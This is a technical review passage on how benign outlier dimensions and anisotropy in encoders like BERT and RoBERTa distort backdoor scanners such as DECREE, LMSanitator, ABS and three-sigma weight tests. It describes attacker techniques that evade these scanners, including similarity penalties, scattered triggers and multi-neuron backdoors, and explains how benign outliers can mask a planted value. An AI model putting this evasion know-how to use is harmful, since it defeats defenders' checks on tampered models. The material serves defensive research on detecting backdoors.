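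In a simple prediction layer, dimension i adds Wₜᵢ · hᵢ to the score of word t, where W holds the layer's weights. If the weights for dimension i are close to zero, or almost the same for every word, even a value of 180 barely changes the probabilities, because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. Cosine similarity doesn't use these weights, so the same value dominates it.

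Macocco and colleagues found a similar case in OPT-13b, a text generator. Its four outlier dimensions were about 29 standard deviations above the mean, but removing them reduced its prediction accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.5%, apparently because their contributions cancelled out. In Pythia-12b, removing 36 less extreme outliers reduced accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. How extreme a dimension is is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's accuracy depends on it.

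### Why training produces outliers

Puccetti and colleagues trace outlier dimensions to the uneven frequency of words. In BERT-base, they correlated the size of the hidden states at dimensions 308 and 381 with token frequency in the training data. The correlation reached about 0.5 in some layers but was near zero for random dimensions. For 381, it peaked in the middle layers, where disabling that dimension also did the most harm. For 308, it peaked in the early layers, although disabling 308 did more harm in the late ones.

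To test for causation, they trained a smaller model, BERT-medium, three times from the same starting weights:

| Training text | MNLI accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| separator after every sentence, many frequent words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

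Making frequent words rarer nearly eliminated the damage, as the frequency theory predicts. But replacing words at random also degrades the text, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the third model may depend less on outliers simply because it is worse. The second model is hard to explain with any theory centred on the separator. Its training data had about a tenth as many separators, and it had one harmful outlier instead of two, but that outlier was far more damaging.

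Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model and a speech model, and suspect this is because their vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens. But they found two in a Vision Transformer, which reads image patches and has no vocabulary. Removing both lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

Removing outlier dimensions also affects word predictions inconsistently. Without its outliers, BERT predicts frequent words more often, whereas most of the text generators that Macocco and colleagues tested predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues note that the models and the rules for selecting outliers differ, so the two results may not concern the same phenomenon.

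Ziyang Luo and colleagues argued in 2021 that the extreme values in BERT's outlier dimensions come from the position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in the text. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the outlier dimensions in BERT's input embeddings, including the position embeddings, and the distortion persisted, so the input alone can't be responsible. Position clearly affects how similar tokens are, though. In layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between first tokens of different sequences, compared with 0.564 between tokens elsewhere. RoBERTa's counterpart to [CLS] normally comes first, so the high similarity expected of [CLS] in early layers may persist through most of a clean RoBERTa.

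The 2023 study by Bondarenko and colleagues offers the most detailed mechanism. An attention head sometimes has nothing useful to add to a token, but softmax makes its attention weights sum to 1. The head therefore learns to put nearly all of its attention on a separator or full stop and to read almost nothing from there. This requires a large gap between scores. If the other scores are equal, putting 99% of the attention on one of 128 tokens takes a score about 9.4 higher than the rest, and 99.9% takes about 11.8. Because LayerNorm shrinks large values before they reach the head, the feed-forward block in the preceding layer has to produce even larger ones. Training keeps pushing these values up because no finite gap brings the weights on the other tokens to exactly zero.

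If this is right, letting the heads reach zero should remove the outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch with a modified softmax that turns each attention weight p into

clip( 1.03 · p − 0.03, 0, 1 )

Any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. The largest activation fell from 735 to 20 on average, and the model predicted hidden words slightly better than before. Zeroing only weights below about 0.003 lowered the largest activation to just 688.

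This is stronger evidence than the frequency experiment because the intervention didn't harm the model. But it concerns extreme activations and doesn't establish whether the intervention would also remove rogue dimensions or extreme LayerNorm parameters. The explanations are also compatible, since separators and full stops are among the most frequent tokens and attract much of the attention from heads. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT's attention to such tokens largely disappeared in an example sentence once they disabled dimensions 308 and 381.

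### Attention sinks and massive activations

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. BERT's separator token behaves like one. Sinks often occur together with massive activations, huge values in a few dimensions of a few tokens. According to Macocco and colleagues, these values are about 1,000 times the mean, and a model typically has four or fewer. Sinks and massive activations are both common in clean models, so neither is evidence of tampering by itself.

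Most recent research on them concerns text generators. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks produce the extreme values. Each block adds its output to a running total, so the values persist until late blocks add similar values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the output of the responsible feed-forward block in an affected dimension k is roughly

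λₖ · (s · h)²

where h is the block's normalized input, λₖ is a large constant and s is nearly the same direction for all affected dimensions. A token that points along s makes all of them jump at once, in nearly fixed proportions. The first token of a text almost always does. In seven models, at least 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when Sun and colleagues put them first.

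The extreme values then dominate the representations of those tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the affected tokens differed at first, but their cosine similarity approached 1 after the early blocks. Ordinary training produces this convergence, though it looks much like the collapse that a backdoor trigger causes. The values return to normal before the final output, so this kind of convergence should mainly affect scans of inner layers.

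Attention sinks don't depend on massive activations. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalization step after each block, the largest activation dropped from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of attention sinks barely changed (46.0% to 44.7%). This makes it doubtful that the Llama mechanism applies to BERT unchanged. Llama-style generators normalize only the input to each block, whereas BERT normalizes the running total after every addition, which should limit how far extreme values can accumulate. There seems to be no comparable study of encoders from 2025 or 2026.

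*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear abruptly within one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to one feed-forward block, where certain columns of the weight matrix already have the same shape as the activations.

It is less clear why training favours massive activations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that sinks concentrate the training gradient on a few tokens and that massive activations dampen it. This is plausible because normalization divides by the length of its input, so a longer vector receives a smaller gradient. As in Sun and colleagues' experiment, changing the architecture suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks in place.

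*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) gives another reason for caution about BERT. For each component that contributes to attention sinks in GPT-2, some other model has sinks without it, so no single mechanism explains sinks in every model.

### Outliers move between checkpoints

A list of known benign outliers for one encoder doesn't apply to another. Kovaleva and colleagues compared Hugging Face and Google checkpoints of the same BERT-base configuration and found outliers at different positions, positive in one checkpoint and negative in the other. The two checkpoints share an architecture but may well come from separate training runs.

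Outlier positions also vary in other encoders. In one of the MultiBERTs, the outliers are at 218 and 674, not 308 and 381. The published BERT-medium has them at 400 and 427, while a BERT-medium that Kovaleva and colleagues trained themselves had only one, at 417. This variation is expected because renumbering the dimensions consistently throughout a transformer doesn't change what it computes, so position 308 isn't special before training starts. Random differences in the starting weights probably have a large influence. Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from identical weights. The two trained on natural wording both developed an outlier at 378, but the one trained with replaced words had outliers at 353 and 362.

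Outlier dimensions keep the same positions within a single training run. Puccetti and colleagues found the same two outliers in all the checkpoints of their MultiBERT. A fine-tuned copy of an encoder will probably keep the original's outliers too, since fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining. An extreme dimension at an unfamiliar position is therefore more suspicious in a model said to derive from a known checkpoint than in one trained from scratch.

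## How anisotropy misleads tests for collapsed embeddings

In a strongly anisotropic encoder, the embeddings are already similar to one another before a collapse test starts searching, so even a real backdoor can make them only slightly more similar.

How much anisotropy misleads a scanner depends on what the scanner measures. DECREE scans image encoders using cosine similarity, which a single rogue dimension can dominate. LMSanitator scans text encoders using squared distances and entropy, which respond to such a dimension quite differently. The effect of anisotropy on either scanner is still inferred from their formulas and a few published numbers.

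### How DECREE works

DECREE looks for the smallest patch that gives unrelated pictures nearly the same embedding. It starts from a random patch made of a pattern t and a mask m. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the picture x the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

(The published equation has m and 1 − m the other way round, but minimising the mask would then make the patch larger.) DECREE puts the patch on a batch of 128 pictures, computes the average cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings, and adjusts pattern and mask to solve

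minimise ‖m‖₁ subject to average cosine > 0.99

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. DECREE divides the size of the final patch by the largest size possible for an input, and flags the encoder if this relative trigger size is below 0.1. For comparison, a solid 10 × 10 pixel square on a 32 × 32 picture has a relative size of about 0.098.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the idea with two encoders and 1,024 random pictures, to which they add the attacker's real trigger:

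| Encoder | Average cosine without the trigger | Average cosine with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

The same patch raises the average cosine by 0.07 in the clean encoder and by 0.75 in the backdoored one. To reach 0.99 in a clean encoder, a patch has to cover much more of the image. In the examples shown in the paper, the patches had relative sizes of 0.111 to 0.191 for clean encoders and 0.043 to 0.054 for backdoored ones.

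DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of 111 clean ones. In all three backdoored encoders it missed, the attacker's target was a caption. The attacker used several wordings of the caption as targets at once, so the triggered embeddings were less concentrated and the search needed a larger patch to bring them together.

### One threshold for every encoder

Feng and colleagues argue that one threshold is enough for all encoders, whatever their architecture or input size. When they pooled all 444 encoders, the area under the ROC curve was 0.998, meaning that a randomly chosen backdoored encoder had a smaller trigger than a randomly chosen clean one 99.8% of the time.

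The encoders in that experiment were all ResNets, with 18, 34 or 50 layers, and all had contrastive training, which pushes the embeddings of unrelated pictures apart. The team also used a contrastive method to fine-tune its copy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. The only published baseline for a clean encoder is 0.22, and the others may well be similar. The experiment therefore supports a common threshold for encoders with similar geometry, but it didn't include encoders like BERT and RoBERTa, whose baselines range from about 0.5 to above 0.9.

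DECREE doesn't handle text triggers, so its threshold of 0.1 doesn't apply directly to BERT. A text version would have to measure trigger size differently, for example by the number of inserted tokens. But it would still need a cutoff for how similar embeddings must be to count as collapsed, and that cutoff depends on their baseline similarity.

### A constant dimension

An invented encoder shows how. Suppose an embedding has 768 dimensions. One of them always has the value c, and the other 767 vary independently from text to text, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The constant dimension adds c² to the dot product of any two embeddings, and the rest add about 0, so the average cosine is

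A = c² / (c² + 767)

This is 0 if c = 0, 0.51 if c = 28 and 0.82 if c = 60. These values of c are large but not absurd, given that one dimension of XLNet averages 180.

Now suppose that inserting a phrase into every text makes the 767 varying dimensions more alike, so that their values in two texts have a correlation of r. At r = 0 the texts have nothing in common beyond the constant, and at r = 1 their embeddings are identical. The average cosine becomes

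cos = (c² + 767 · r) / (c² + 767) = A + (1 − A) · r

To reach a threshold T, the correlation must therefore be at least (T − A) / (1 − A).

| c | Average cosine before | r needed to reach 0.9 | r needed to reach 0.99 | Rise in cosine at full collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 60 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.18 |

The column for a threshold of 0.9 shows mimicry. With c = 60, a correlation of only 0.43 reaches that threshold. In an encoder without the constant, the same correlation would give a cosine of 0.43, which is too low to count as collapse. A scanner that searches many possible triggers could well find one that has such a mild effect in a clean model.

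The last column shows how anisotropy can mask a backdoor. If c = 60, even a perfect backdoor raises the cosine by only 0.18. A defender might calibrate a test on the two image encoders above and flag any encoder in which the trigger raises the average cosine by more than 0.41, halfway between the clean and backdoored results. That test would miss every backdoor in the encoder with c = 60. It would also miss the real backdoor that Zhao and colleagues put in BERT, where the trigger raised the average similarity by only 0.30, to 0.9908. That trigger closed 97% of the gap between the baseline and 1, compared with 99% for the image encoder, so the two backdoors were about equally strong.

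In the example, the constant dimension stays the same when the trigger is present. A POR backdoor would overwrite it with +1 or −1, like every other dimension. Two triggered texts would still have a cosine close to 1, so the rise would still be 0.18. But a triggered text and an ordinary one would have a cosine close to 0, compared with 0.82 for two ordinary texts. A test that compares triggered texts only with one another would not detect this difference.

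### What a target of 0.99 changes

DECREE's target of 0.99 is much harder to reach by accident than 0.9. With c = 60, the correlation still has to be 0.94. If the formula is roughly accurate for real encoders, BERT-base, whose average cosine is 0.549, would need a correlation of 0.98, close to the 0.99 that an isotropic encoder needs. A baseline of 0.5 is therefore only a small problem for a search with such a strict target.

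Very high baselines can cause false positives. RoBERTa-base, with a baseline of 0.954, would need a correlation of only 0.78. Both baselines are for averaged sentence embeddings, so the numbers for [CLS] could differ. In most layers of RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between first-token embeddings is already above 0.99, so a text version of DECREE that used those embeddings would reach its target without any trigger. The smallest trigger would have a size of zero, and the scanner would flag every clean RoBERTa model.

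A strict target can also exclude a backdoor's own trigger. The triggered similarities of 0.9904 and 0.9908 exceed the target by less than 0.001. If a backdoor pulled texts together slightly less tightly, its trigger would fall short of the target, and the search would have to find something larger.

Feng and colleagues tested an attacker who exploits this by adding a penalty for similarity among triggered pictures. They trained ten encoders at each strength of the penalty:

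| Strength of the penalty | Relative trigger size | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.056 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.084 | 93.6% |
| 1 | 0.140 | 69.9% |
| 2 | 0.276 | 31.0% |

With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker has to lose about 30 percentage points of attack success to evade detection. But if high baselines made triggers smaller in clean encoders, the defender would have to lower the threshold to avoid false positives. At 0.08, the attacker could evade detection with an attack success rate of 94%. The scan would also miss some ordinary backdoors, because the average relative size was just above 0.08 when the attacker's patch was green (0.082) or purple (0.081) instead of white.

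### How LMSanitator searches a text encoder

Words are harder to search than pixels because they can't change gradually. LMSanitator avoids this problem by inserting seven trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, at a random position among a text's token embeddings. These vectors don't have to correspond to real words. The aim is to find the attacker's predefined vector, which doesn't require finding the exact trigger.

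The search runs two copies of the encoder f, one with the soft prompt p and one without. It adjusts the prompt to minimise the sum of two losses. The distance loss rewards a prompt for moving the output away from the ordinary one:

L_dist = − average over texts of MSE( f(x ⊕ p), f(x) )

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between two vectors. The diversity loss rewards a prompt for making the outputs of different texts alike. It takes one dimension at a time, compares its values across a batch of 32 texts, and computes their Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread:

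L_div = − average over dimensions of Entropy( values of that dimension across the batch )

If all 32 texts have the same value, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 32, about 3.466. The scanner therefore needs a large distance and an entropy close to this maximum. A third loss steers it away from vectors it has already found.

LMSanitator restarts this search 30 times, each time from different token embeddings, using 2,000 clean sentences. It keeps an output as a candidate if the distance exceeds a threshold. It then discards the candidate if any number in the soft prompt lies outside the range of the encoder's real token embeddings, or if the entropy is too low. LMSanitator flags the model if at least one candidate remains.

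Wei and colleagues found that architectures differed in their sensitivity to the thresholds and the learning rate, so they tuned these separately for each architecture:

| Encoder | Distance must exceed | Entropy must exceed | Initial learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 0.2 | 3.446 | 0.002 |
| BERT-large | 0.2 | 3.446 | 0.002 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.5 | 3.449 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.1 | 3.446 | 0.02 |

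The distance thresholds differ by a factor of five, and no single value seems to have worked well for all four encoders. Differences in clean geometry could explain this, but Wei and colleagues did not look into it. They tuned the settings on five backdoored models per architecture and don't mention any clean ones.

### Why a constant doesn't fool the diversity loss

Entropy is computed from probabilities, but an encoder's outputs can be negative. Wei and colleagues don't explain how they convert the outputs to probabilities. The usual method would be a softmax over the 32 texts, and thresholds just below ln 32 are consistent with this. If they used one, a dimension that is constant across the texts doesn't affect the loss, because a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs.

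For small differences between texts, the entropy of a dimension is approximately

ln 32 − s² / 2

where s² is the variance of the dimension across texts. An entropy of 3.446 then corresponds to a variance of about 0.04. In the invented encoder, the variance across texts is 1 − r, so the correlation has to reach about 0.96 whether c is 0, 28 or 60. A cosine threshold of 0.9, by comparison, required correlations of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.43.

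A single dimension with very high variance can't push the average entropy past the thresholds either. At worst its entropy is zero, which lowers the average over 768 dimensions by 0.0045, less than the thresholds' margin of 0.017 to 0.020.

Anisotropy can still affect this loss by reducing the variance. LayerNorm keeps an embedding's length roughly fixed, so a larger shared component leaves less to vary between texts. If the squared values average 1 per dimension, an encoder with an average cosine of A has an average variance of about 1 − A. Provided that this variance is spread fairly evenly, the encoder passes the entropy threshold at A = 0.96 without any soft prompt. BERT-base is far from this value, but RoBERTa-base is close, at 0.954. Real outputs may be larger or smaller than the assumed scale, which would change the value of A needed to pass.

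The entropy threshold is strict, and attackers can exploit that too. Wei and colleagues trained POR backdoors in RoBERTa-base with an extra loss that scatters the triggered outputs. At one strength of this loss, the attack still worked 78% of the time, but LMSanitator detected only half of the models. At the next higher strength, the attack worked 41% of the time and LMSanitator detected 3% of the models. With scattering, the trigger also often changed the label to one the attacker had not intended.

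### One dimension can reach the distance threshold

The distance loss squares the differences, so one large change can outweigh hundreds of small ones. If the distance is an average over 768 dimensions, and only one dimension shifts, the shift needed to reach a distance D is

√(768 · D)

The required Euclidean shift is about 8.8 for LMSanitator's default threshold of 0.1, 12.4 for the 0.2 threshold for BERT-base, and 19.6 for the 0.5 threshold for RoBERTa-base. Large models have 1,024 dimensions, so the same thresholds require somewhat larger shifts.

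Whether a dimension can shift that far depends on why it is extreme. In layer 11 of BERT-base, dimension 308 has a LayerNorm scale of 1.671, so a shift of 12.4 would take a change of 7.4 in the normalized value, which is large but possible. Dimension 381 has a scale of only 0.185 and is extreme mainly because of its bias. The same shift would take a change of 67, but normalized values in a vector of 768 numbers must stay within ±27.7, so the largest possible change is about 55. A dimension like 381 can therefore raise every cosine in the model and still be unable to reach the distance threshold by itself. These parameters are from layer 11, and the scanner presumably uses the output of layer 12, where they may differ.

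The calculation also depends on which [CLS] output is used, and Wei and colleagues do not specify this. They refer only to "[CLS] outputs" and to MSELoss, a PyTorch function that by default averages over all values. If the output is the final hidden state, the shifts above apply. But many programs use BERT's pooled output, which passes the [CLS] vector through one more layer that limits every value to between −1 and 1. No dimension could then change by more than 2, so a single dimension would add at most 4/768, or about 0.005, to the distance, which is too little to reach any of the thresholds.

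Even with the hidden state, a shift in one dimension shouldn't produce a false positive unless the other dimensions also stop varying, because the entropy filter would remove the candidate. Wei and colleagues report runs the filter would catch, including some on clean models, in which the distance grew while the outputs stayed diverse. A rogue dimension would produce this pattern, but so would a prompt that scattered the texts in all directions. The paper doesn't break the distance down by dimension, so it doesn't show which occurred.

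These failed runs could contribute to masking. The distance loss is unbounded when it uses the hidden state, so the search may keep pushing one sensitive dimension instead of moving toward the predefined vector. The filter would then discard the result, wasting one of the 30 restarts. A real backdoor easily passes the distance threshold once the search finds it, because changing most of the 768 dimensions to +1 or −1 typically gives a distance of about 1 or more.

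### Matching signs

If LMSanitator flags a model, the user can keep it and monitor its inputs. The monitor compares the sign of each output dimension with the signs of every predefined vector that the search found. If more than 80% of the signs match, it treats the text as containing a trigger and deletes words until the match disappears. A false alarm removes words from a clean text but doesn't change the verdict on the model.

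Wei and colleagues calculate how often a clean text's embedding would match more than 80% of the signs of the attacker's vector. Assuming that each sign matches independently with a probability of 0.5, they put the chance at about 10⁻⁶⁶ in 768 dimensions. They also consider an attacker who knows which signs are common in clean outputs and chooses the vector to fit. They estimate that this raises the match probability to at most 0.75 and the chance of a false alarm to 0.00052, or 0.00007 with 1,024 dimensions.

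Both calculations treat the dimensions as independent, which is a doubtful assumption for BERT. Its sentence embeddings use only about 50 effective directions by the IsoScore measure, so many dimensions must vary together. The number of independent signs isn't the same as the number of effective directions, but a smaller number makes a big difference:

| Independent signs | False alarms if each matches with probability 0.5 | False alarms if each matches with probability 0.75 |
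| --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | about 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.05% |
| 100 | about 1 in 7 billion | 10% |
| 50 | about 3 in a million | 16% |

In practice, false alarms therefore become common only if the dimensions are correlated and the predefined vector also has the signs that clean outputs usually have.

A shared component can cause that second condition only if it is spread over many dimensions. If every dimension had a mean two thirds of a standard deviation away from zero, its usual sign would occur 75% of the time, and the average cosine would be 0.31. With a mean one standard deviation away from zero, these figures would be 84% and 0.5. A predefined vector with the same signs would then match most clean texts. But BERT's dominant dimension contributes only one of 768 signs, so a rogue dimension that makes a cosine test unreliable hardly affects a test based on signs.

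The published results suggest that the monitor works well. Wei and colleagues found that clean texts usually matched less than 70% of the signs and triggered texts more than 90%. In four cases they examined in detail, the monitor lowered accuracy on clean text by an average of 0.075 percentage points. However, the clean match rates may conflict with the theory. If the signs were independent and each had a probability of 0.5, between 44% and 56% of them would match in nearly every text. Rates near 70% would therefore mean that the signs are not independent or not evenly balanced.

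### LMSanitator's false positives

LMSanitator classified 92.8% of 960 models correctly. Half of them were clean, and it wrongly flagged 29 of these. The errors depended heavily on which output it scanned:

| Encoder | [CLS] | Mask token | Ordinary tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 0 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| BERT-large | 8 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9 of 60 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
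| RoBERTa-large | 7 of 60 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

In total, LMSanitator flagged 10% of clean models on [CLS], about 3% on the mask token and 1% on ordinary tokens. Anisotropy would explain some of these false positives, since RoBERTa-base is much more anisotropic than BERT-base and had more of them on all three outputs. The [CLS] vector also starts out identical for every text, so it might be easier to make its outputs converge than those of other tokens.

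But four encoders are far too few to show that anisotropy is the cause. Wei and colleagues made their clean models by fine-tuning the original encoder of each type on six datasets with 20 random seeds each. The 60 scans of RoBERTa-base therefore all concern descendants of one pretrained model. A peculiarity of that model would affect all of them, so they count as only one data point in a comparison between encoders. With four encoders, a ranking by anisotropy would exactly match a ranking by false positives one time in 24 by chance alone. The paper doesn't report the anisotropy of any of these models, so it is unknown whether the two rankings match.

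The encoders also differ in other ways, including their vocabulary, their training data and the scanner settings used on them. The search used a learning rate ten times higher for RoBERTa than for BERT, which could easily produce stranger soft prompts. RoBERTa-base had the most false positives of the four despite having the strictest thresholds, so lenient thresholds can't explain them.

The high rate on [CLS] has other possible explanations. The team tuned the thresholds on BToP backdoors, which target the mask token, then used the same thresholds for [CLS]. Fine-tuning a classifier also tends to pull the [CLS] outputs of texts with the same label together, which may make it easier for a search to bring them all to one point.

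Wei and colleagues conclude that LMSanitator tends to miss backdoors in large models and raise false alarms on base models, because its search converges less easily in large ones. The missed backdoors fit this explanation well, with 35 of 240 missed in the large models and 5 of 240 in the base models. The false positives don't fit it, since across all three outputs there were 13 in the base models and 16 in the large ones. BERT shows the opposite of the predicted pattern, with no false positives in the base model and eight in the large one.

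They also warn that a soft prompt with extremely large or small values can cause unusual outputs even without a backdoor. The range filter should remove these prompts, but it checks each value separately. If token embeddings were normally distributed, their values in each dimension would extend about four standard deviations either side of the mean. A prompt vector near the limit in every dimension would pass the filter, although it would be about four times as long as a typical token embedding and unlike any real word. Some of the 29 false positives may come from such vectors.

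The false positive rate also depends on the number of restarts, because a single surviving candidate flags a model. RoBERTa-base had 9 false positives in 60 scans of 30 restarts each, or roughly one false candidate in 185 restarts if every restart is equally likely to produce one. Doubling the restarts to 60 would then raise the false positive rate from 15% to about 28%. Wei and colleagues recommend more restarts for large models to find more of the missed backdoors, but this would presumably also increase the false positives on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large.

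## How outlier dimensions mislead tests on neurons and weights

A common way to find unusual values is to flag everything more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the LayerNorm parameters of a clean BERT-base, this rule flags 188 values, with some in every layer. A scanner that treated these values as signs of tampering would falsely report a backdoor.

Outlier dimensions mislead some neuron tests more easily than others, depending on which part of the network the test examines and what it compares that part with. The effects described below are inferences from how each test works, except where a measured result is given.

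### What counts as a neuron

The word "neuron" can refer to several things in a transformer. In each layer of BERT-base, the feed-forward block expands a token's 768 numbers into the values of 3,072 inner neurons, then uses a weight matrix to turn these back into 768 numbers. This output is added to the hidden state, which has 768 positions, called coordinates or dimensions. Row i of the weight matrix holds the 3,072 weights that determine how much each inner neuron contributes to coordinate i.

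| Object | Number in each layer of BERT-base | Effect of a benign outlier dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner feed-forward neuron | 3,072 | indirect at most |
| Hidden-state coordinate | 768 | extreme activations |
| LayerNorm parameter | 768 scales and 768 biases after each block | extreme scale, bias or both |
| Row of the output weight matrix | 768 | unusually large or small total weight |

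Kovaleva and colleagues added up the absolute weights in each row and flagged rows whose totals were more than three standard deviations from the mean. In BERT-base, this again selected the outlier dimensions 308 and 381. In RoBERTa-base, dimension 588 stood out in the weight rows, the feed-forward biases and the LayerNorm biases. Inner neurons are numbered separately, so no inner neuron corresponds to dimension 308. But some inner neurons must produce the large values there, and a test of inner neurons might flag those neurons.

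### A three-sigma rule on clean BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues publish enough statistics on BERT-base to apply the rule to the final LayerNorm of every layer. These are the results for five of the twelve layers, with the distance of each outlier from the layer's mean in standard deviations:

| Layer | Scales flagged | Biases flagged | Dimension 308 (scale, bias) | Dimension 381 (scale, bias) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
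| 1 | 12 | 6 | −7.4, −13.0 | −6.3, 1.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 11.8, 15.3 | −15.8, 5.2 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 18.7, 2.6 | −13.5, 11.8 |
| 11 | 9 | 5 | 13.8, −9.2 | −10.2, 18.7 |
| 12 | 13 | 5 | −13.3, 4.9 | −3.6, 0.0 |

Across all twelve layers, the rule flags 188 of 18,432 parameters (121 scales and 67 biases). If the parameters were normally distributed, it would flag about 50.

A defender who ignores dimensions 308 and 381 removes only 39 of the 188 flags. The other 149 are three times as many as a normal distribution would produce, because LayerNorm parameters have heavy tails even without these two outliers.

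The stricter rule that Kovaleva and colleagues use to define outlier dimensions removes all the scattered flags but keeps dimensions 308 and 381, which are benign. Making the rule stricter therefore concentrates the flags on benign outliers.

### How two benign values hide a planted one

In the earlier masking example, a single benign value of 60 hid a planted one. Much smaller outliers can do the same. For example, an invented set of 768 values might contain 765 ordinary values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, two benign outliers of 20, and one planted value of 4. Without the two benign outliers, the planted value would lie almost four standard deviations from the mean, and a three-sigma rule would flag it.

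The benign pair raises the standard deviation to

√( (765 · 1² + 2 · 20² + 4²) / 768 − 0.057² ) ≈ 1.43

where 0.057 is the new mean. The planted value now scores (4 − 0.057) / 1.43, or about 2.75, and escapes. The two benign values score about 13.9, so the rule flags the wrong dimensions and misses the right one.

The same thing can happen with BERT's actual parameters. In layer 11, the biases have a standard deviation of 0.068, which would fall to about 0.045 without dimensions 308 and 381. A planted bias of 0.13 would score 3.8 with the smaller standard deviation but only 2.5 with the larger one.

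The usual remedy is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. Three extreme values out of 768 hardly affect it. For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. In the invented example, the scaled MAD is about 1, so the planted value scores 4 and the rule flags it.

However, the benign pair now scores 20. About two of the 765 ordinary values should also lie beyond three standard deviations by chance. The defender therefore gets about five suspicious dimensions, and the only planted one isn't the most extreme. No threshold can keep the value of 4 and drop the values of 20, so the defender needs other information to tell them apart.

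### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for a neuron that controls a classifier's output. The idea comes from experiments that apply electric current to parts of a brain and observe the response. The scanner runs a clean input through the classifier and varies one neuron while holding the others in its layer fixed. The neuron is a candidate if some value of it strongly raises the score of one label whatever the input.

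*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) reports that ABS marks the ten most likely neurons in this way. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), ABS then searches for a small trigger that activates a candidate neuron as strongly as possible while changing the other neurons in the layer as little as possible. ABS flags the model if the trigger succeeds on more than 88% of inputs.

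Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models and detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings, using only one sample input per label. They warn that a clean neuron can also control a label if it represents a strong and distinctive feature. The trigger search is meant to separate such neurons from planted ones.

A benign outlier in an encoder could easily become a candidate. Suppose a linear head reads the hidden state and has weights W. Changing coordinate i by Δ then changes the gap between the scores of labels a and b by

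(Wₐᵢ − W_bᵢ) · Δ

If the scanner varies each coordinate over its usual range, a coordinate with ten times the range has ten times the effect with the same weights. Dimensions 308 and 381 are extreme in most of BERT-base's twelve layers, so a scanner that tests every layer separately counts them as up to 24 neurons. These could fill all ten candidate places, and a planted neuron ranked eleventh would then be left out of the trigger search.

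The trigger search would probably rule out many benign candidates. For example, hardly any text could move dimension 381 far in layer 11. Dimension 308 responds more to the input in that layer, but a false positive would still require a short phrase that drives this dimension and changes the label for nearly every text.

LayerNorm causes a further problem even without outliers. ABS relies on changing one neuron while the rest of the layer stays fixed. But if it raises one coordinate to 60 just before LayerNorm, and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation rises to about 2.4. LayerNorm then shrinks the other coordinates to about 42% of their former size. The head receives much less information about the text and may favour one label for that reason alone. A version of ABS for BERT should therefore stimulate coordinates after LayerNorm, where the others stay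 fixed.

A bare encoder also has no labels, so a defender could instead measure how far the embedding moves, but cosine similarity would be a poor measure. In the invented encoder from the discussion of collapse tests, one dimension is always 60 and the other 767 have a variance of 1. Setting the constant dimension to zero lowers the cosine similarity with the original embedding to 0.42, while setting an ordinary dimension to zero leaves it at about 0.9999. By this measure the constant dimension appears to control the encoder, although it contains no information about the text.

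The backdoor may not depend on a single neuron. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) trained an image backdoor that works only if both a yellow triangle and a red square are present, so several neurons must activate together. It easily evaded ABS. A POR backdoor fits the single-neuron assumption even less well, because it spreads its signal over all 768 coordinates of the [CLS] output. ABS could then report the benign outliers and miss the backdoor in the same model.

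### Pruning quiet neurons and loud ones

Fine-Pruning removes dormant neurons on the theory that they are reserved for the trigger. Outlier dimensions have large values on most clean text, so Fine-Pruning should not remove them as suspected backdoor neurons.

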